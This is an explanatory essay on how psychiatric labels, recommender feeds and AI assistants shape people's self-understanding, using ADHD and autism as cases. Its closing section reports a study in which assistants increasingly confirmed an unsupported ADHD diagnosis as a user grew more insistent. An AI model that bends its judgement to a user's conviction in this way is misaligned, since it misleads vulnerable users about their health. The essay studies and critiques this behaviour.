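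People with broad concepts of mental disorder tend to apply them to themselves. Tse and Haslam (2024), in *Broad Concepts of Mental Disorder Predict Self-Diagnosis*, analysed answers from 474 American adults. Their summary in The Conversation, *Do you have a mental illness*, reports that 42% believed they currently had a disorder, and that distress was the strongest predictor of this belief, followed by concept breadth. Among equally distressed people, those with broad concepts were substantially more likely to report a disorder.

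Tse and Haslam counted anyone who believed they had a disorder as self-diagnosed, even if a professional had told them so. A professional had told most of the 42%. People who had diagnosed themselves without a professional still tended to have the broadest concepts of disorder. The survey can't show whether the broad concepts or the self-diagnosis came first. Someone who decides she has an anxiety disorder may start to see disorders in her friends, which would produce the same correlation.

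### From believing it to feeling worse

The psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed in 2023 that mental health awareness efforts are themselves adding to the number of problems people report. Part of their "prevalence inflation hypothesis" is benign, because some people learn to recognise and report symptoms they really had. The rest is a causal chain that feeds itself:

awareness efforts → people interpret mild distress as a disorder → they see themselves differently and change what they do → their symptoms get worse → reported rates rise → more awareness efforts

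Their example is someone with mild anxiety who concludes that she has an anxiety disorder and starts to avoid parties. She never learns that she could have coped with them, and her anxiety grows. This would be an example of what Hacking called a looping effect, with campaigners in the role of experts.

Good experimental evidence supports the step from awareness to self-diagnosis. Sandra and colleagues demonstrated it for ADHD. They also cite an experiment by Jones and McNally in which people who learned a broad definition of trauma became more likely to call a mildly distressing experience traumatic.

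The evidence that a label changes how people cope is weaker. Ahuvia, Schleider and colleagues (2024), in *Depression self-labeling in U.S. college students*, surveyed 1,423 students, of whom 22.2% said they had depression. Those students felt less control over their depression (p = .002) and were more prone to catastrophic thinking (p = .013) than students with equally severe symptoms who did not say they had it. They also used planning less, were less likely to look at a problem in a different light, and were more favourable towards medication but not towards therapy. Chance alone would rarely produce such differences, but the p-values don't measure their size.

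Ahuvia and colleagues measured everything at one time, and students with equal symptoms today can have very different histories. A student in her third episode of depression has more reason to call it depression than a student in her first, and more reason to doubt that she can control it. So the label may not have lowered the students' sense of control, even though Altmann and colleagues found that a label makes strangers seem less in control.

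Reavley and colleagues found no support for their predictions that people who labelled Sam's milder problems as depression would be more distressed themselves and less inclined towards self-help, such as exercise. When Sam had symptoms below the diagnostic threshold, people who used the label were more likely to say that in Sam's place they would see a health professional (by 0.25 points on a five-point scale) or take medication (0.34). They were also slightly more likely to say they would avoid situations that made them anxious (0.21), the behaviour Foulkes and Andrews worry about. But avoidance was one item among many, and the question was about what people thought they would do in someone else's position.

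The evidence that labels make symptoms worse is mixed. In the ADHD workshop experiment, participants' beliefs changed but their symptoms did not. The researchers may have missed a small worsening, because they adapted a six-month symptom questionnaire to cover one week and their sample was only large enough to detect effects of about 0.38 standard deviations or more. Sandra and colleagues cite the trauma experiment as finding no increase in anxiety, while Haslam and Tse cite it as finding more post-traumatic symptoms after an unpleasant experience. Both could be correct, because they refer to different measures.

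*Why Mental Health Awareness Can Harm* (Sandra and Inzlicht, 2026) cites research on expectation by Lebowitz and Ahn, in which believing that depression is genetic magnified people's memory of depressive symptoms. News about their genes can't have caused people's past symptoms, so it must have changed what they remembered or were willing to report. That is a change in self-understanding, and it could raise survey rates of depression even if no one had felt worse.

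In other experiments, people who had first learned about the dangers of loneliness felt worse after time alone, and people who had first watched a video about "wind turbine syndrome" reported headaches and fatigue after exposure to sham turbine noise. Expectation can therefore produce at least mild, temporary symptoms. But these participants hadn't necessarily taken on a diagnosis, and their symptoms were very different from a lasting disorder.

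The longest studies took place in schools. Sandra and Inzlicht list trials of classroom programmes, including mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy, after which at least some pupils had worse symptoms or well-being for several months. It is hard to run such programmes without teaching pupils about disorders, but they also included exercises, discussions and many hours away from ordinary lessons. Sandra and Inzlicht acknowledge that none of these trials tested whether self-reinforcing labels and expectations caused the harm.

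Haslam and Tse add that Australians who sought treatment for fairly mild anxiety or depression got worse more often than they got better. This isn't strong evidence against treating them, because people who start with low symptom scores have more room to go up than down, and some would have scored worse a few months later without treatment. The loop as a whole remains a hypothesis, because there is strong evidence for its early steps but little that it sustains itself.

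### Relief, explanations and access to help

Uta Frith, a psychologist who has studied autism since 1966, doubts many of the diagnoses that adults now receive. Yet Frith (2026), in *Autism spectrum disorder*, accepts that people diagnosed as adolescents or adults often report overwhelmingly positive effects. They say the diagnosis explains their lifelong struggles and frees them from blaming themselves. Alan Levinovitz and Awais Aftab call the therapeutic effect of a diagnosis, independent of any treatment that follows, the "Rumpelstiltskin effect", after the fairy tale in which a queen escapes a bargain by learning a man's name.

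Frith thinks it comes partly from how people reason about categories. In an experiment by Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, participants read about someone who behaved slightly oddly. Some descriptions attributed the behaviour to a disorder the researchers had made up, and others to a vague personality tendency. Participants took the made-up disorder to be a real underlying cause. An explanation can therefore satisfy people even when it has no content, so Dana's relief on hearing "ADHD" is not evidence that she has it. But "I'm lazy" also explains very little, and is much more painful to live with.

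Diagnoses bring practical benefits too. In *Problem-sustaining patterns*, a Dutch team asked patients, clinicians and others what was worth keeping in the idea of a mental disorder. Their answers included recognition of what a person has been through, evidence-based treatment advice, specialised care, sick leave and social security. Respondents also named flaws, including stigma, a tendency to treat too many problems as medical, and blaming individuals for social problems. Altmann and colleagues cite a 2018 review of qualitative studies of young people, by O'Connor and colleagues, as showing that a diagnosis can bring more lenient treatment from others and access to community and professional support. Young people's views of themselves also changed, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

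People who can't get an assessment may seek some of these benefits by diagnosing themselves. *Self-Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (Underhill and Foulkes, 2024) analysed 1,195 Reddit comments. One theme was that self-diagnosis offers self-understanding when the health system is out of reach. Another was that it can become self-fulfilling, and a third was that "now no one is believed", including people with serious conditions. The comments also expressed a lot of anger at teenagers who had diagnosed themselves on social media. Reddit commenters are not a representative sample, but their comments show that adopting a label may help one person and harm others who share it.

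Going without a label has disadvantages too. Ahuvia and colleagues estimated that 39.0% of their students met the criteria for major depression, far more than the 22.2% who said they had it. By that estimate, at least about 17% of the sample met the criteria without using the label. Reavley and colleagues' respondents were more willing to see a health professional when they recognised Sam's major depression as depression. Awareness campaigns aim for this effect, and some have also measurably improved public attitudes, according to *Mental health awareness*, the National Elf Service's summary of a recent review by Foulkes and colleagues.

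Most of the evidence that a diagnosis brings relief is testimony from people who accepted theirs. People who rejected their diagnosis, or who felt better for a month and then worse, are less likely to write about it. Researchers could get better evidence from a clinic with a waiting list by drawing lots for the early appointments and comparing how the two groups feel about themselves six months later.

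### Diagnostic identities or missed need

If labels bring relief and support, people have reasons to hold on to them. In *The rise of diagnostic identities in society*, Veldmeijer and van Os (2026) worry that a diagnosis can then become part of who someone is, which they call a "diagnostic identity". They describe someone who feels immediate relief when she receives a diagnosis after a very hard period, and who over time applies it to more and more of her ordinary experiences. Health systems encourage diagnostic identities by requiring a diagnosis before they will pay for care. Online communities where people present themselves by their diagnoses encourage them too.

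A central objection to psychiatric labels is that people mistake a description for an explanation. Clinicians diagnose ADHD from a pattern of inattention and restlessness. If a patient then says that she can't concentrate because she has ADHD, and that she knows she has ADHD because she can't concentrate, her reasoning is circular. If she has built her identity on the explanation, she may feel that anyone who points this out is denying who she is. The reasoning isn't always entirely circular, since a diagnosis can also predict which treatments are likely to help, and some disorders are highly heritable. But patients who are told they have ADHD will rarely notice the difference between describing their symptoms and explaining them.

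Veldmeijer and van Os present no new data for their argument, and they don't estimate how many people have such an identity. They accept that the struggles behind these identities are real. In the one experiment that came close to testing their idea, Altmann and colleagues found that labels did not make a problem seem more central to a person, but their participants were guessing about a stranger.

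On a rival view, more people are taking on diagnoses because services used to miss them. The British government commissioned the independent Fonagy review to examine the question. Carnall Farrar's *ADHD Review* (2026) summarises its interim findings, which were that the number of children waiting for an ADHD assessment rose from about 21,000 in 2019 to about 270,000 in 2025, while the underlying prevalence stayed at around 5% of children. England has roughly 12 million people under 18, so 5% would be about 600,000. The waiting list could therefore consist entirely of previously unassessed children with ADHD, or it could include a great many children without ADHD whose parents or teachers had come to suspect it.

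If clinicians had lowered their threshold, newly diagnosed people would probably have milder difficulties than those diagnosed ten years ago. Carnall Farrar, a consultancy, notes that routine data are not yet good enough to show whether severity has changed. A fall in severity could also mean that doctors were finding cases they used to miss, since those were probably milder on average than the cases they caught.

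Anxiety and depression are different, because their measured prevalence has risen. The mental health charity Mind (2026) reports from the interim findings that the share of adults in England with a common mental disorder rose from 15–16% in the early 1990s to around 23% by the mid-2020s. Centre for Mental Health's *Interim report of prevalence review confirms that rising distress is real* (2026) takes the findings as confirmation of a genuine rise in distress. This is probably at least partly right, but such surveys depend on what people report about their own feelings, and Foulkes and Andrews's hypothesis is partly about changes in those reports.

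The Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026) was finalised on 9 October. According to Hits Radio's *ADHD and autism review finds risk of overdiagnosis*, the review "cannot conclude that overdiagnosis is occurring at scale" but warns of an increased risk of it. It gives the example of a very lonely student who gets antidepressants when she needs more company. *Putting 'overdiagnosis' to bed* (2026), by NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, presents the review as having found that there is no large-scale overdiagnosis. The review doesn't go that far, since failing to find large-scale overdiagnosis in poor data doesn't show that there is none.

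Frith argues against the missed-need view for autism. In a Swedish population of nearly 3 million, boys outnumbered girls by about three to one among people diagnosed before 15, but the sexes were almost equal among those diagnosed later. Frith reasons that if doctors were just catching up on girls they used to overlook, they should by now be diagnosing many more girls in early childhood, and they aren't. She also cites a study in which people diagnosed late differed genetically from those diagnosed early and had more in common with people who have ADHD, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. She suspects that many people diagnosed late have a different condition.

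The argument about girls is weaker than it looks. The missed-need view also predicts that the early ratio will stay where it is, and that women will keep getting their diagnoses late, if parents and teachers still overlook autism in young girls. The genetic finding is harder to dismiss, though people with depression or ADHD see more clinicians and so have more chances to get a late autism diagnosis. Even if Frith is right about the label, these people's need for help may be just as real, and she thinks they should get support designed for their actual difficulties.

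### When the label comes from software

The workshop experiment is the closest evidence for predicting what will happen to Dana. Her feed and her assistant gave her much of what those students got, including lists of symptoms, a personal story and an invitation to ask whether it was her story too. The experiment suggests that her belief that she has ADHD will grow and last at least a week, whether or not it is true. It gives no reason to expect her concentration to get worse. But Dana had symptoms before she saw any videos and might have scored too high to take part, so in her case a stronger belief could also be a more accurate one.

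The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to feeds and assistants. The students attended one workshop with no individual interaction, led by someone introduced as a doctoral student in clinical psychology. A feed returns to the subject for weeks, and an assistant responds to details of the user's own life. Both could make a label more convincing, but people may also discount labels that come from software. Sandra and Inzlicht expect social media and generative AI to amplify the harms of awareness efforts, but researchers have yet to test this. Every participant in the label experiments read or heard the label, so the results don't apply to categories that a recommender uses internally and never shows.

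A direct test would randomly assign users to an assistant that names a disorder or one that discusses the same difficulties without naming it, then measure their beliefs and symptoms some months later. Sandra and colleagues suggest adapting their ten-minute nocebo lesson for chatbots. They screened out the people most likely to have undiagnosed ADHD, so their experiment doesn't show whether the lesson would dissuade someone who has it from seeking an assessment.

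## Recommenders that sort users without telling them

Unlike the participants in the label experiments, Dana never sees her category, and there may be no word for it. Hacking thought that people change by acting under a description, so it isn't obvious that a category without a name could change anyone. For a loop to run, Dana's clicks have to place her near particular users, and that placement has to change her feed. She then has to conclude something about herself from what she sees, and her later clicks have to change the category.

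### From clicks to a position in a space

Bjerring and Busch (2024) explain in *Artificial intelligence and identity* that machine learning systems commonly represent a person as a vector, or list of numbers. Each number is a coordinate in a space with many dimensions, and people with similar records lie close together. One dimension might stand for how much someone likes science fiction. In many recommenders, though, the system learns the dimensions during training, and nobody has a name for them.

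Suppose there were only two dimensions, one for ADHD videos and one for cookery, and that Dana starts at (0.20, 0.60). The system scores a video by multiplying its coordinates by hers and adding the results, so a pure ADHD video at (1, 0) scores 0.20 and a pure cookery video at (0, 1) scores 0.60. Whenever she finishes a video, the system moves her a fifth of the way towards it:

new position = 0.8 × old position + 0.2 × video

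One ADHD video moves Dana to (0.36, 0.48), and a second moves her to about (0.49, 0.38). ADHD videos now rank above cookery, although she may have watched both out of boredom and may be no more interested in ADHD than before.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts the feedback loops in automated decisions into five types, according to which part of the process a decision affects. In a "feature" loop, the decision changes only what the system can observe about a person. For example, viewing time depends on what the recommender offered, so it can change even if the user's interests stay the same. An "individual" loop changes the person, as when recommended news shifts a reader's political opinions. In a "model" loop, past decisions determine the data that engineers use to retrain the system. A bank, for instance, has repayment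 data only for people it lent money to.

The other two types of loop are easy to overlook in a feed. A "sampling" loop changes who takes part. For example, when people with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, its developers are left with data from native speakers. An "outcome" loop changes the result that the system is predicting. If a bank considers a borrower risky, it charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

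Hacking's looping effect requires at least an individual loop and a model loop. Dana's two videos changed her position in the space but not the space itself, much as a patient's diagnosis can change while the diagnostic manual stays the same. The category changes when many people's viewing changes. If thousands of tired 23-year-olds start finishing ADHD videos, the retrained model will predict that tired 23-year-olds like these videos, and the platform will show the videos to more such people. This looks like concept creep, except that no committee decided to broaden the category. But curiosity alone could produce this change, so a growing audience for ADHD videos doesn't show that anyone has come to see herself differently.

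### How quickly a feed changes

Researchers can study the early steps of the loop with automated accounts. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave bots different interests and had them watch TikTok's "For You" feed. The feed strongly amplified videos that matched a bot's interests, usually within the first 200 videos, or less than two hours of viewing at half a minute each. As the amplification grew, the bots engaged less with hashtags they hadn't seen before.

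In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) studied mental health videos by running 30 new TikTok accounts for the first week of January 2026. On the first day, each account searched either for phrases expressing distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", or for help, such as "depression help". A language model then processed each video and determined how long the account watched it. Some accounts watched mental health videos for an extra 25 seconds, some skipped them and spent longer on other videos, and some watched every video for six to eight seconds.

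Mental health videos made up about 45% of the feeds of accounts that lingered on them, 11–13% for accounts that skipped them, and 16–20% for accounts that treated all videos alike. The wording of the search made little difference to these shares, but it did affect the mix of videos. Accounts that had searched for help and kept watching got more supportive ones. Videos that encouraged self-diagnosis were one of the two largest types of potentially harmful content, although a language model labelled the videos and its judgements of harm matched a human's only moderately well.

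Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has a lasting effect even when the user avoids the subject afterwards. Their design doesn't quite establish this because all 30 accounts had searched, so some of the remaining 11–20% could be what TikTok shows any new user. The effect of watching is much clearer because the accounts started from similar levels and differed in how they watched.

Both audits used bots, which have no view of themselves to change, so neither can show whether a person would have drawn any conclusion about themselves from these feeds.

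### The statistical individual and the life story

Bjerring and Busch argue that such a system represents a peculiar sort of person, whom they call the "statistical individual". The system places someone in a reference class, a group of people with similar records, and infers that she probably has the other properties that members of that class tend to have. People ordinarily think about who they are differently, in terms of the continuity of a body, of memories and beliefs, or of a life story in which later events make sense in light of earlier ones.

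A bank might refuse a man a loan because a run of overdrafts places him, in its model, among people who tend to default. He may see those overdrafts as how he learned to handle money, and as the reason he will now repay. The model's basis for sorting people is even further from how they understand themselves when the predictors mean nothing to them. ASTA, a Danish system no longer in use, estimated how long unemployed people would stay out of work. Its fifty inputs included the average time of day of a person's meetings at the job centre and the longitude of their home, which few people would mention when explaining why they were out of work.

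An odd predictor can still be a good one, though, and the man with the overdrafts may be deceiving himself with a coherent but false life story. The argument shows that the two representations differ, but not which one a person should believe.

A feed also supplies some of what the sorting leaves out. The loan applicant gets only a refusal, whereas Dana sees a woman talking about lost keys and wasted afternoons. Dana's coordinates contain no story, but the recommender uses them to choose videos that do, and she can fit those stories into her own. She can also learn the name "ADHD" from the people in the videos, even if the recommender has no category for it.

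Users invent names for groups too. TikTok users speak of the "sides" of the app, such as Frog TikTok. One user interviewed for *The Algorithmic Crystal* (Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2022) found herself among the "no sabo" kids, Mexican Americans who don't speak Spanish well, and was glad to discover how many of them there were. When neither creators nor users have a name for a group, such as people who play slow songs on Thursday nights, the sorting could still change what those people want, but it is hard to see how it could give them a new description of themselves.

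### Reading the feed as a verdict

Lee and colleagues interviewed 24 Californian students, most of whom believed that TikTok's algorithm had learned who they were from their behaviour. One said, "the algorithm is just you." They expected it to reflect many sides of them and to keep up as they changed. One was sick of her Instagram page because it was still full of Disney, which she had loved at 16. A few disliked what they saw because they thought it was accurate, for example when their feeds filled up with the snack food they liked.

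Many also tried to correct the recommender's profile of them by pressing "not interested", saving videos they wanted more of, or watching selectively. One white student noticed that she was seeing mostly white creators and began liking videos by Black ones. If she did this partly to become someone with broader interests, her likes reflected who she wanted to be as well as what she already enjoyed.

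These interviews are good evidence that people compare their feeds with their self-concepts, but weaker evidence that feeds change those self-concepts. The student who was sick of Disney, for example, already knew that she had moved on and blamed the algorithm for being slow. In *Mirror of Your Mind*, a Real Life essay on posts that begin "TikTok thinks I'm", some users wonder if the app has detected something they have missed, such as ADHD or bisexuality, while many others are amused that it is wrong about them. Some people credit the feed with revealing their sexuality to them, though people who come out have often had other hints. In *Coming Out through Algorithms*, Heggestad examines such accounts and criticises them for emphasising the technology at the expense of everything else involved.

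Autism is the best-studied case. In *TikTok as algorithmically mediated biographical illumination*, Alper, Rauchberg and colleagues examined videos and comments about autism diagnosis. For many of the users, a diagnosis made sense of their past (the "illumination" of the title), whereas sociologists have tended to see diagnosis as disrupting a person's self-concept. The researchers coined the term "platformed diagnosis" for cases where a recommender is part of this process. Users' reflections on whether they are autistic shape what TikTok shows them, which prompts further reflection. According to Northeastern University's *Is TikTok helping autistic people self-diagnose?*, some users had never considered autism until the feed put it in front of them, "gently or sometimes not so gently" in Alper's words.

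For some of these people, the videos made it easier to seek a formal diagnosis. Others valued the company of people like them, or a kinder explanation of their past, whether or not a clinician agreed. Alper's team also worried that a feed might "out" someone as autistic, or suggest autism to people who aren't autistic and weren't looking for a diagnosis. Videos and comments don't show how common each outcome is, because people who watched autism videos and decided they weren't autistic had little reason to post about it. *Deconstructing Information About Autism Diagnosis in Adults on TikTok* (Brennan, Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) notes that recent research has found much of TikTok's autism content misleading or inaccurate.

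A feed full of ADHD videos can make it much more likely that Dana has ADHD and still leave the probability low. Suppose, using invented figures, that 3% of adults have ADHD, and that 60% of them and 10% of everyone else would end up with such a feed. Out of 1,000 adults, 18 would have both ADHD and the feed, and 97 would have only the feed. The chance that someone with the feed has ADHD is then 18 in 115, or about 16%, roughly five times the 3% for adults overall. Even this increase overstates what Dana should learn from the feed, because she already knows that she finds it hard to concentrate and that she watched the videos to the end. The only new information comes from the comparison with other users, so if she treats the feed as an independent opinion, she counts her own behaviour twice.

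### Advertisements as implied labels

The most direct experiments on hidden sorting concern advertising. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) tested whether an advertisement can act as a social label even when it doesn't state one. In an experiment described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes and then all saw the same advertisement for an invented restaurant that served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advertisement was chosen based on their browsing, told others that it was based on their age and gender, and gave the rest no reason.

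Students who thought the advertisement reflected their browsing were more likely to say it implied they had sophisticated tastes in food, and were more interested in buying a discount coupon for the restaurant. Targeting by age and gender did not increase interest in the coupon. In another experiment, people who believed they were shown an advertisement for a green product because of their behaviour saw themselves as greener and were more likely to donate to an environmental cause. But advertisements for outdoor gear did not change the self-image of people with no interest in the outdoors.

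In the restaurant experiment, the researchers treated every student the same way by showing them the same advertisement. The students differed in whether they believed that someone had drawn a conclusion from their behaviour. The researchers had not classified anyone as sophisticated, so there was no category for the students to discover. These results bear on the view that a category people never see can change them only through how others treat them. Cosmos Institute calls such classification "covert" and attributes its effects to social cues and treatment.

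A defender of the treatment view could fairly reply that the sorting was no longer hidden once the researchers had announced it, but the students heard only that sorting had taken place and worked out the category themselves from the slogan. Similarly, TikTok users know that the feed depends on what they watch, and they guess the rest. So the treatment view seems right about people who have no idea they are being sorted, such as a borrower who doesn't know that other customers pay less. It is wrong about people who know they are being sorted and can see some of the results, because they can also use the way they are treated to guess their category.

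The experiments measured effects within a session or shortly afterwards, and feeling a little more sophisticated is a much smaller change than concluding that one has a disorder. Most people would also welcome the labels the experiments used. In her master's thesis *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, Petro (2020) tested an unwelcome label. She told students that a system had read their Instagram data and chosen an advertisement for fitness classes, with either a flattering or an unflattering caption. The 120 complete responses gave some support to the idea that an unflattering advertisement can temporarily change how people see their appearance.

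That support is fragile. Students who saw the unflattering version did not find it any more personal when Petro said it was personalised, perhaps because they disliked what the claim implied and dismissed it. The result is also hard to interpret because her analysis adjusted for how personal the advertisement seemed, which the claim of personalisation could have changed.

### The outbreak of tic-like behaviour

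From 2019, clinics in several countries saw young people who had suddenly begun to jerk, hit themselves or shout words, and they saw many more during the pandemic. The symptoms resembled Tourette syndrome, but that usually begins gradually in early childhood and is more common in boys, while most of these patients were teenage girls or young women. The psychiatrist Kirsten Müller-Vahl and her colleagues in Hannover noticed that their patients' movements and phrases, including "flying sharks", closely matched those of Jan Zimmermann, a German with Tourette syndrome who appeared on a popular YouTube channel about his condition. They proposed that this was a mass sociogenic illness, in which symptoms spread from person to person without an underlying physical disease, and that it had spread through social media. Some patients recovered quickly when doctors told them they did not have Tourette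 syndrome.

Other specialists put more weight on the stress and isolation of the pandemic, and on the anxiety and depression many patients already had. Not every patient reported watching videos of tics. These explanations are compatible with copying from videos. Stress could explain why cases rose so sharply in 2020 and which teenagers were vulnerable, but it can't explain why strangers shouted the same odd phrase, and the first German cases came before the pandemic. Copying best explains those details.

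It is much less clear that recommenders were responsible. People can find a famous channel through a search or a friend. A teenager who has started to twitch also has good reason to look up tics, and her feed would then fill with videos about them. To isolate the recommender's effect, researchers would need viewing records from before the symptoms began, showing how each patient found the videos.

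The outbreak led specialists to change a classification by drawing up separate criteria for "functional tic-like behaviours", so that doctors could tell these patients from people with Tourette syndrome. This is close to the loop that Hacking described, but the diagnosis was public and named, and doctors argued about it in journals. The outbreak is therefore better evidence that videos can spread symptoms than that hidden sorting can change people.

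### The feed compared with the clinic

In the clinics Hacking describes, a psychiatrist who diagnosed multiple personality could be asked to defend the diagnosis. The psychiatrist had a definition, colleagues who shared it, and a patient who could answer back. On a video platform, the work of classifying people is divided among engineers who set the weights, creators who decide what to say about ADHD, and viewers who supply the data. If the result misleads Dana, each group can truthfully say it was only partly responsible.

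A feed can also form around a new interest in an afternoon, while committees take years to revise a diagnostic manual. Feeds can unlearn an interest quickly too. The accounts that skipped mental health videos saw far fewer of them by the second day, whereas a mistaken psychiatric diagnosis can stay in someone's records for life. A manual puts everyone with a disorder under one heading, but a recommender's vector can be detailed enough to fit only one person. That person can't campaign alongside others in the same category, as autistic people did when they lobbied the manual's authors.

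In *Loops, ladders and links*, a sociological essay on how people and machine learning systems learn from each other, Fourcade and Johns (2020) describe how users adapt to this arrangement. Platforms need a constant supply of data, and users learn to look for themselves in it, seeing a walk as a step count and a friendship as a position in Snapchat's ranking of their contacts. Fourcade and Johns argue that users not only monitor themselves in order to conform but also come to understand themselves through the data they produce. They support this with examples rather than measurements, and it probably fits some users far better than others, since many people have never looked at their step count.

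In *Algorithmic Subjectivities*, Baumer, Taylor and colleagues go further and argue that users and algorithms bring each other into being, so that neither is fully formed before they interact. Their example is a Facebook user who "likes" a post and then hides it. She may want to encourage a friend without seeing more posts like it. The example seems to count against the theory, since she has a purpose that the two buttons can only clumsily express. The theory also makes influence harder to study, because if users are not fully formed before they interact with a feed, it is difficult to say what the feed changed.

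People who want to contest how a feed sorts them can mostly only press buttons and hope the feed changes. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 21 people who had anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, some of whom may have been self-diagnosed. Participants could not clearly connect what they did on a platform with how their feeds changed or how they felt afterwards, a problem the researchers call "entanglement". Unlike a patient who knows which diagnosis she is rejecting, someone who can't tell what she has been sorted by may lack the words for her complaint, which philosophers discuss as hermeneutical injustice.

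### Showing users their profiles

One remedy is to let users see and edit the categories that platforms apply to them. Cosmos Institute recommends this and says the edits should last. X, formerly Twitter, already lists the interests it has inferred about a user deep in its settings, where one user found AI research, Arsenal and capybaras. Users can delete an interest, but the system keeps testing new categories and may strengthen old ones. Participants in Milton and colleagues' study also wanted explicit control, including ways to tell a platform why they had watched something. A user who watched a distressing video because a friend sent it could then say so.

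The advertising experiments give a reason for caution about telling users how they have been sorted. The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, written by the researchers themselves, reports that behavioural targeting changed people's self-image only when they knew about it. The industry's AdChoices icon, which marks targeted advertisements for transparency, may therefore cause much of the change. Few people knew what the icon meant, so its actual effect may have been small, but a page that said "ADHD" would be much harder to miss.

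Users can correct a profile only if they recognise its mistakes, and the evidence conflicts on whether they do. People with no interest in the outdoors were unmoved by advertisements for outdoor gear. But Petro cites a study by Eslami and colleagues in which many participants who saw wrong inferences about their interests looked for reasons why these might be right. In another, by Hautea and colleagues, people often assumed that an inference reflected something they had done online even when they couldn't remember doing it. People may accept a doubtful label, such as Dana's, even if they would reject one that is plainly false.

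Vectors pose a further difficulty because they have no list of labels to reveal. To show Dana a readable profile, a platform would have to translate her coordinates into words, which would create a named category where there had been none. An interest in ADHD videos could become "ADHD". Hiding the profile wouldn't protect her either, because she already guesses at it from her feed, and her guess may be more dramatic than the truth.

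Much therefore depends on what the page says. A platform could tell Dana that it showed her a video because she had finished two others on the same subject, and that people who finish those often finish this one. That would give her something to correct and make clear that nobody had examined her. The explanation would have to be true, and Jamie and colleagues cite research in which TikTok's explanations often failed to match the behaviour behind a recommendation. Someone who is already worried might still take an accurate explanation as a label. Platforms could test this by randomly giving users an explanation based on their behaviour, a list of inferred interests, or neither, and asking them some weeks later how they would describe themselves.

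## Assistants that tell users what kind of person they are

An assistant communicates in words, so when Dana asks what is wrong with her, almost any reply will describe her in some way, whereas a video platform can choose whether to put a user's coordinates into words. The assistant may confirm a label she brought to the conversation, or retell what happened to her in a way that makes her look better than she did in her own version. She may also come to see herself as more like the assistant, even if it never comments on her character.

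### Evidence and conviction

Dana's assistant concluded that her history fits ADHD, as she had half hoped. *When conviction outpaces evidence* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such answers depend on what the user already believes. It used 24 scenarios in which an adult has trouble with attention. In eight, the fuller history pointed towards ADHD. In another eight, it still gave too little evidence for a diagnosis. In the last eight, it pointed to a better explanation, such as lost sleep, anxiety or burnout.

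Each scenario had two versions, which began with the same message and built on it over four more steps. In the evidence version, the user kept adding facts that a clinician would ask about. For example, someone who put off boring tasks added that they had no trouble with other tasks, had not been like this as a child, and were coping well. In the conviction version, the same person added no such facts but became more certain that they had ADHD.

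The researchers put every step to ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant Doubao twice, collecting 1,440 replies in total. Two trained raters looked for "diagnostic boundary failures", meaning replies that conveyed more certainty than the user's information supported. A reply could fail by treating an online test as a diagnosis, or by giving self-management advice that assumed the user had ADHD.

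| Step | What the user adds in the conviction version | Failures, conviction version | Failures, evidence version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet (same opening in both) | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| 2 | A positive result from an online screening test | 13.9% | 8.3% |
| 3 | Recognising themselves in ADHD content | 20.1% | 9.0% |
| 4 | Greater certainty that they have ADHD | 29.2% | 9.7% |
| 5 | A request to confirm it without a formal assessment | 38.2% | 11.8% |

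Over all five steps, the assistants failed in 22.2% of replies to the conviction version and 9.6% of replies to the evidence version. The gap was already wide at step four, before the user had asked for confirmation. When the history contained too little evidence for a diagnosis, the median reply in the conviction version shifted from insufficient evidence to likely ADHD, while the median reply in the evidence version didn't change.

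Even so, most replies to the most insistent users stayed within bounds, and the assistants handled real evidence fairly well. When users supplied facts that pointed to another explanation, the median reply went from calling ADHD possible to calling it unlikely. Such an assistant could help Dana see that sleeping five hours a night might explain her trouble, if she mentions her sleep.

ChatGPT failed least often in the conviction version (15.0%), followed by Gemini (20.8%) and Doubao (30.8%). All three failed a little over twice as often in that version as in the evidence version. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found no firm evidence that conviction affected one assistant more than another. The ranking may not hold for later versions, since they tested those available in July and August 2026.

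A user's conviction and screening result are some evidence that they have ADHD. Qin and colleagues cite primary care figures showing that 12–22% of people who screened positive on a common ADHD questionnaire had the condition. They therefore allowed replies to go as far as saying that ADHD was possible and worth assessing, and counted a failure only when a reply claimed more than the information supported. They also measured how often an assistant moved at least one level towards ADHD between the first and last steps, which was 43.8% for ChatGPT and 75.0% for Doubao. This measure was less careful, because it may have counted moves that their own standard allowed.

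The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the user's conviction from the effect of the words that expressed it. By the last step, the conviction prompts averaged 106 words and mentioned ADHD six times, while the evidence prompts averaged 67 words and mentioned it about once. Repeating a word may steer a language model towards it whatever the user believes. It would help to test a version in which the user mentions ADHD just as often but grows surer of *not* having it. If the assistants became too dismissive of ADHD, they would be agreeing with the user, but if they still drifted towards it, repetition would be the likelier cause.

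The raters did not know which assistant had written a reply, but they could tell from its content which version they were reading, and might have judged replies to an insistent user more harshly. They agreed 92% of the time, but that does not rule out a shared bias. All 24 scenarios also used the same script for growing conviction, so the result may depend on its wording.

At the last step of the conviction version, the researchers judged 93.8% of ChatGPT's replies, 85.4% of Gemini's and 70.8% of Doubao's "appropriately bounded", which leaves 24 of the 144 replies that were not. Yet they also counted 48 replies at that step as confirming the diagnosis without support, so at least half of those must have been judged "appropriately bounded" too. The two judgments are hard to reconcile, but perhaps the researchers counted a reply as bounded if it included a disclaimer, even when the rest of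 it assumed the user had ADHD. The steady rise from step to step doesn't depend on this overlap, but the 38.2% may include some fairly mild overstatements.

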